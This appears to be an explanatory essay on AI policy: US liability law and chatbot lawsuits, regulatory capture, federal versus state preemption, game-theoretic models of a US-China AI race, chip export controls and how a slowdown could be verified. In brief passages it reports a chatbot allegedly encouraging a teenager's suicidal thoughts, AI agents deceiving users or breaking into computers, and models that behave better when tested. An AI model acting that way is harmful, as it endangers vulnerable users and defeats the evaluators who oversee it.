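The bill closest to a general federal law is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the progressive lawmakers Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

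The November elections improved the prospects for a law. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring reports support in both parties for compulsory safety rules for frontier developers, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a law would need either President Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

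### Making a company pay for the harm

Regulators try to prevent harm, while liability makes a company pay for it afterwards. Companies A and B would fix their assistants if each had to pay for all 6 units of harm its assistant does to outsiders. But since shipping earns 5 more than fixing, liability changes their choice only if victims recover more than five-sixths of the harm. If victims recover half, each company expects to pay 3, and both still ship. A court could make up for the victims who never win by awarding double damages to those who do.

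Victims in the United States have two main ways to sue. In a negligence claim, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their harm. In a product liability claim, they must show that the product's defective design or lack of a proper warning caused the harm, but they generally do not have to prove that the company was careless. This helps when the company holds the evidence.

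If AI companies all cut back on safety, negligence claims against them could weaken, because each company can point out that its rivals took no more care. US courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. An AI company that skipped a safety test might similarly be negligent even if all its competitors skipped it too.

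Such claims can involve competition, as in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he took his own life, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 for negligence and product liability. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o one day before a Google event. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he broke its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT.

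If the allegation about the launch is true, OpenAI accepted a higher chance of releasing a harmful model in order to beat a rival. To win damages for that decision, the parents would also have to show that longer testing would have led OpenAI to change the model, and that the change would probably have saved their son. A suicide can have many causes, and a chatbot's contribution is hard to isolate.

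Chatbot lawsuits can still put pressure on companies before any verdict. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother who had sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide go ahead with her product liability claim. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. But a settlement leaves no ruling on whether the chatbot was defective, so other companies learn little about what the law requires.

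European victims may find it easier to prove their cases. A new EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes a defect or its cause excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely.

### Where liability falls short

Liability works best when a fault does serious, visible harm to a particular person. Someone who gets slightly worse advice from a flattering chatbot won't sue, and neither will a reader who sees an exaggerated death toll. Millions of such small harms may add up to a large one for which no one is held liable.

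At the other extreme, a harm may be too large for a company to pay for. Suppose a company with assets of 50 has a 1% chance of causing 5,000 in damage. The expected harm is 50, but the company can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is 0.5. It would refuse to spend 1 on a repair that removed the whole danger. No one would be held liable for a catastrophe that killed the people who might have sued.

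Courts are also slow compared with the AI race. The Raines sued 15 months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and a trial and appeals can take years more. A company that expects to dominate the market within months may assume it can easily afford a later judgment. Han and colleagues conclude that holding careless companies responsible for bad outcomes should limit unsafe development, at least when the race is long. This suggests that liability is less dependable in a short race.

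Insurance can make a company pay some of these future costs now. An insurer that expects to pay for a company's accidents has a reason to inspect its safeguards and charge careless companies a higher premium. A law requiring insurance would stop rivals from saving money by going without it. But insurers need data on past losses to set accurate prices, and there is little for frontier AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies.

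US nuclear law offers a possible model. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators must contribute to a common fund. This gives them a financial reason to care about one another's safety, on top of their fear of losing public support. The arrangement resembles the jointly owned insurer that one expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues suggested for AI. However, the law limits the companies' total liability, so victims or taxpayers would bear part of the cost of a very large accident.

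These gaps are a reason to combine liability with regulation. Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every regulation. Otherwise a company would have no reason to do more than the rules required, even to guard against dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the rules. thezvi agrees, calling liability vital but insufficient on its own.

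### Whether regulation protects the largest companies

Frontier developers that ask for regulation may be trying to keep out competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules in its own interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The accusation gained force in October 2026 with the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of its lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including its provisions on overriding state law, according to UA.News.

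Regulation can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. A safety audit that costs $10 million is a small expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. In his model of the AI supply chain, Tsoy finds that minimum safety requirements raise spending on safety, but that strict ones cut profits and might drive the language model provider out of the market. The survivors would then face less competition.

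The main defence is to exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and Amodei's limit to frontier developers would both do this, so most of the cost would fall on the companies accused of capture. A computing threshold needs regular review, however, because more companies will cross it as training becomes cheaper. In a reply reported by UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the debate on AI is public and many voters distrust the industry. If he is right, capture is less likely in the initial law than in the detailed rules that an agency writes later, when fewer people are watching.

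Capture can also produce a law that is too weak. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn against a federal law that requires only basic disclosures and stops states from demanding more. They cite Microsoft's support for a facial recognition law in Washington state that many critics considered weak, while campaigners elsewhere wanted to ban police use. A weak law would bind every competitor equally but leave all of them careless, so an equal duty solves the problem in premise 4 only if it is demanding enough to reduce the harm.

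### Rules that come too early or cover the wrong thing

Karnofsky (2024) writes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that regulating before governments know what works could produce badly designed rules that obstruct progress, but waiting could mean tolerating high levels of risk. He thinks research alone could take decades to settle how to manage the risks. He suggests that companies instead try out imperfect safety practices early and keep revising them, and that policymakers encourage this.

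Legislators can't revise a statute as quickly as a company can revise its policy, but they can write lasting duties into the law and let an agency update the tests and thresholds, as Amodei proposes. This makes the rules more adaptable, but it also gives the agency more power and lobbyists more opportunities to influence them.

A rule can also slow companies down where care brings little benefit. Outside the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues advise against reversing companies' choices, but suggest that encouragement could still help where care is already in companies' interest and they have not yet realised it. Harm to outsiders widens the range of risks that justifies a binding rule, so the case for regulation is stronger for agents that break into other organisations' computers than for faults that mostly annoy a product's paying customers.

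It also matters which company in a supply chain has to act. Tsoy cites a model by Laufer and colleagues in which one company provides a language model and another builds on it. In that model, a weak safety requirement can lower total investment in safety. Tsoy doesn't find this effect in his own model, which includes competition between the companies that use the language model. The results differ because the two models use different assumptions about costs and bargaining, so a regulator should check what each company does after a new rule takes effect.

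A national law also can't bind foreign developers that sell nothing in the country. Amodei would address this by combining domestic rules with controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. Whether that is enough depends on how governments respond to one another.

### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

Congress could make federal AI law a floor, which would let states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would stop them. Technology companies want a ceiling. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state laws would be costly, confusing and self-defeating. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that a federal override of state laws would improve the federal budget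 by about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

The complaint about a patchwork has some merit. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said conflicting state rules could hurt smaller businesses most and lead some services to leave a state. But most of those 131 laws probably have little to do with frontier developers, which are few and large. A developer can usually meet the strictest state's safety standard everywhere instead of training a separate model for each state. A floor would then let one large state raise the standard for the whole country.

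States have so far done more than Congress, and the Trump administration has tried to restrain them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026, the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable" that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

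Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told Keith's panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of changes to the FRONTIER Act that would let more protective state laws survive, though not yet the full text. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. There is a good case for letting states go further, because so little is known about which rules will work. If federal law instead set a maximum and it proved too weak, every competitor would be subject to the same inadequate rules until Congress acted again.

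## Rivalry between states

A national law can make every developer in a country slow down, but foreign developers can carry on. Opponents of a slowdown argue that a country that restrains its developers hands the lead to another, which in the United States almost always means China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral pause in work on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

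This is premise 4 applied to governments. Its strength depends on how large the lead is, how much the second-place country would lose, and whether a slower rival would overtake a leader that paused or remain behind.

### How much a pause would cost the leader

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A national delay of six weeks would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and a six-month pause most of it. The estimate covers only released models, so it excludes those that developers use only internally, and the gap may have changed a lot since January.

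Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A country can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in AI models if its companies can buy or rent foreign chips.

These figures show how long a rival needs to reach the point where the leader stopped, not whether it would then go further. Followers can copy, which is easier than discovering. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Suppose a rival is seven months behind and would progress at half its usual speed without new American models to learn from. It would take 14 months to catch up, and would then have to make further advances without a leader to copy.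 Nobody knows how much a rival would really slow down, but the slowdown probably shrinks as Chinese research improves.

The value of winning is even harder to estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that a superintelligent system could make an enemy's nuclear weapons ineffective by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. A government that thinks this outcome unlikely may still act on the fear, because it may consider even a small chance of permanent subordination too high.

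The best argument for racing is about safety. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, and then negotiate rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would want a safety regime once it was ahead. The plan therefore works only if the leader is willing, at some point, to give up some of its lead, which opponents of a slowdown say it must not do.

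A preventive attack is not the most likely outcome, since both countries have nuclear weapons and most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think it would become more likely if one side could see the other's systems improving themselves very rapidly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

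They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all, at least in public. Neither country shows the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that would benefit from it. Two of the three authors had already argued against racing in *Against racing to AGI*. There is some evidence against their view, since Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but this is one company's plan rather than a government's.

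### A model in which the size of the catastrophe deters no one

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that no catastrophe, however bad, would make both governments stop.

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The prize is worth *V*, and the system works safely with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The state that deploys first also pays an investment cost, *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

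leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is in both lines. A state that compares leading with following therefore subtracts the same amount from each, and *D* disappears. Leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* / [π(1 − 2*S*)].

A state that asked only whether deploying was worth it would wait much longer, until

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [π(1 − *S*)].

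Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because states there deploy even though they expect to lose. Suppose that π is 80%, *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and the winner takes everything. The suicide region then covers prizes from 12.5 to 262.5. At a prize of 100, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200, so each state would rather lead. If the catastrophe becomes ten times as bad, the upper limit rises to 2,512.5 but the lower limit stays at 12.5, so the greater danger doesn't deter any state from deploying.

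Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back from a nuclear first strike normally survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. In the AI race, a state that holds back suffers the same catastrophe if its rival's system fails. For the same reason, Tan expects smaller disasters, or "warning shots", to have little effect on the race.

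The result depends on the risk being the same whichever state deploys. Tan relaxes this for a state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. The state then has an additional reason to go first, worth

*D*(π for itself − π for its rival).

With *D* at 1,000 and a believed safety advantage of 10 percentage points, this comes to 100, as much as the whole prize in the example. Tan calls it the saviour premium. The size of the catastrophe matters again here, because a larger one raises the premium and speeds up the race. But by the same formula, a state that thought its rival was more careful would have an equally strong reason to let the rival go first.

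### A model in which a state may pause on its own

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, each state either pauses or races. The model treats pausing as completely safe and applies the 15% risk of catastrophe only if a racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Everyone loses *C* in a catastrophe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but luck also matters, and σ measures how much.

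Let *r* be the probability that the rival would win if both states made the same choice, and let *B* be 0.15/σ. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

*C* > (*W*/0.15) × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *r* − 1.

It prefers to pause even though its rival is racing if

*C* > (0.85*W*/0.15) × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *r* − 1.

These thresholds produce four outcomes. The table shows them for a winner-take-all race (*W* = 1) in which luck matters little (σ = 0.1), first for equal states and then for a leader that is 0.2 ahead. That lead is slightly more than the 0.15 a laggard can gain by racing while the leader pauses.

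| Outcome | What the states do | Equal states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not arise |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not arise | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once *C* is above 0.81. A larger role for luck has a similar effect, because a state gains less by cutting corners when it can't be confident of winning.

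As evidence that fear of a catastrophe is growing, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, American opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. This is weak evidence about the two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and American polls don't measure the Chinese government's views.

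### Whether one state's restraint lowers the risk

The two papers disagree mainly about how one state's restraint affects the total risk. In Tan's comparison, somebody deploys the system either way and it is just as likely to fail, so restraint does not lower the risk. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe.

A pause lowers the total risk far more when the leading state makes it than when the trailing state does. With equal states and the figures above, a state that pauses against a racing rival still wins 18% of the time, and the risk falls from 15% to 12.3%. If the state that pauses is 0.2 ahead, it wins 62% of the time and the risk falls to 5.7%. If it is 0.2 behind, the risk hardly changes, at 14.6%.

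But this is a strange sort of pause, since a country that stopped work on superintelligence would not win the race to build it. If its chance of winning were zero, the risk would stay at 15%, *C* would cancel from the comparison, and racing would be better however bad a catastrophe would be, which is Tan's result. The moratorium paper therefore makes a case for going carefully while staying in the race, and a much weaker one for a state stopping entirely on its own.

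Restraint could still lower the risk if every racing programme can cause an accident, as in the version of the race model where the loser's precautions also matter. One fewer programme would then mean less danger, whoever wins.

**An illustrative calculation.** Suppose the prize is worth 100. If both states race, they split it evenly and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. If one holds back, the other takes the whole prize and the risk is 20%. A catastrophe wipes out the prize and costs each state *C*. A state whose rival is racing can expect

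- 0.7 × 50 − 0.3*C* = 35 − 0.3*C* if it races too;
- −0.2*C* if it holds back.

Restraint pays when 0.1*C* is more than 35, so when a catastrophe costs more than 350.

That threshold depends heavily on how much restraint lowers the risk. If one state's restraint lowers it by only one point, from 30% to 29%, restraint is the better choice only if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 3,500. If restraint doesn't lower the risk at all, no loss is large enough. If the rival left in the race is so careless that the risk goes up, a state that fears catastrophe more has more reason to race. A prize for second place lowers the threshold. If the state that held back still got 25 when all went well, the threshold would fall to 150, given the original drop in risk.

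I don't think anyone can currently say how far the real risk would drop if the United States or China stopped alone.

 The answer depends on how carefully the other country would carry on, and neither government lets outsiders see enough to judge.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust problem

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a trust problem, each state races only because it isn't sure that the other will hold back.

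The same example can be either, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose that if both states hold back, they avoid a catastrophe and still split the prize later. The table shows what one state can expect.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60 | −20 | 5 |
| 250 | 50 | 30 | −50 | −40 |
| 400 | 50 | 0 | −80 | −85 |

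At 100, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (60 against 50) or races (5 against −20), so only a penalty or a smaller prize would help, not reassurance. At 250, they have a trust problem, and a state should hold back if it is more than one-third sure that its rival will. At 400, each holds back whatever its rival does. The trust problem exists from 150 to 350 and is hardest to solve near the bottom of that range. At 160, a state would need to be about 90% sure that its rival will hold back.

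However, the governments will avoid a race only if both see the danger. If one puts the harm from a catastrophe at 100 and the other at 250, the first will race, and the second will race because it knows the first will.

Tan's suicide region also looks like a trust problem if both states can choose to wait. At a prize of 100, the leader gets −130 by deploying, while both states get 0 if neither deploys. In a model from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, mutual restraint can likewise be stable when the cost of losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that this applies before a race begins, and that once it is under way each state has to assume its rival will keep accelerating. That is a fair point if the prize keeps growing, because each state then expects the other to deploy eventually and wants to move just before it does. But the conclusion then depends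 on what the states expect of each other, and an agreement that both could verify might change those expectations.

### What the two governments did in 2026

President Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown in September by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred word for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If he believes that, he probably rates the harm from a catastrophe, or its likelihood, too low for either model to predict restraint.

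China's President Xi Jinping has called for international cooperation on AI, and said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He has also promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. None of this commits China to slowing down, and sharing models freely would make it harder to control who uses them. Alberto reports that the Global Times attacked Amodei's proposal as a plan to exclude China from making the rules.

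The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

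Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding or what would count as enough human involvement.

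These steps could help without slowing anyone down. Shared testing methods might make precautions less burdensome, which would weaken premise 2. Warnings about incidents would give each government evidence of danger, and in the moratorium model governments show more restraint when both take the danger seriously. But by early December the two governments had announced no limits on what either country may train, so premise 4 still held. Their next chance to agree on limits was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump said Xi would attend.

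### Controls on chip exports

The United States has tried to keep its lead by restricting the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. It allows Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip under licence, but not its newer Blackwell chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so the rule depends partly on how carefully these companies check who rents their computers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

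The administration is divided over how far to go. Bessent complained of delays at the Commerce Department, while Trump postponed tougher limits and suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years. Rendall and colleagues see the H200 sales as a sign that even the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

Export controls widen the United States' lead over China but don't directly weaken any of the four premises. The model of Roussel and colleagues suggests that a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. When the lead grows from 0 to 0.2, the cost at which the leader would pause against a racing rival drops from 8.86 to 1.35, but the cost at which the laggard would join a pause rises from 1.59 to 3.56. The controls therefore give the United States room to slow down, which is how Amodei wants to use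 them, and give China more reason to hurry. If the United States doesn't slow down, only the effect on China remains.

The United States could also offer to loosen its export controls in return for concessions such as access for inspectors. That bargaining power may not last. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry, and a country that makes its own chips has less to gain from an American licence. It would also have chips that do not appear in any foreign seller's records.

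### What inspectors would have to count

An agreement to slow down would solve the trust problem only if each state could tell whether the other was keeping to it. AI is harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe, but training the largest models takes a lot of hardware and electricity, which inspectors can look for.

If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, a state would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach the limit in 90 days. This assumes that each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, or about 3 × 10²¹ over the 90 days. The chips would draw some 45 megawatts, as much as a small town, which is difficult to hide. But if better methods made training ten times as efficient, 3,200 chips drawing 4.5 megawatts would produce an equally capable model, and they could fit in an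 ordinary commercial building. The limit would have to fall as methods improved, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

| What inspectors check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales | How much computing power each country has | Smuggled chips, and factories closed to inspectors |
| Large data centres | Where a banned training run could take place | Military sites, and work spread over many small sites |
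| Records of training runs | Whether a run stayed within the limit | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Finished models | Dangerous capabilities and harmful behaviour | Models a state keeps back, or that behave better when tested |

Checking records is the most technically ambitious of these. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. A developer would have to hand over a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. They could then confirm the size of the run without repeating all of it, though they would need a way to protect the developer's secrets.

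Counting chips does not reveal whether an AI agent deceives its users or breaks into other organisations, so an agreement about harmful behaviour would also need tests of the models and access to staff. Companies have only started to grant such access to evaluators from their own side of the rivalry.

States have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. The understanding on military AI resembles the 1972 convention more than the 1987 treaty. Unlike missiles, though, which had no civilian use, a data centre that trains a banned model may also serve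 hospitals and banks.

Even perfect inspection might not restrain both states until the end of the race. Tan expects it to slow the race while both are far from a dangerous system, because each can see that it has time. Once inspectors report that one state is close, the other may rush to deploy an unsafe system before it loses. Tan proposes promising the loser a share of the prize. With the figures used earlier, that share would have to be about 49% for both states to wait as long as their joint interest requires. It is hard to see what would make the winner hand over that share if winning brought the power to ignore everyone else.

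Researchers have not yet shown that inspectors could find a hidden training run quickly enough for the other state to respond, or that they could examine data centres without learning valuable secrets. Neither government has said it would let the other's inspectors in.
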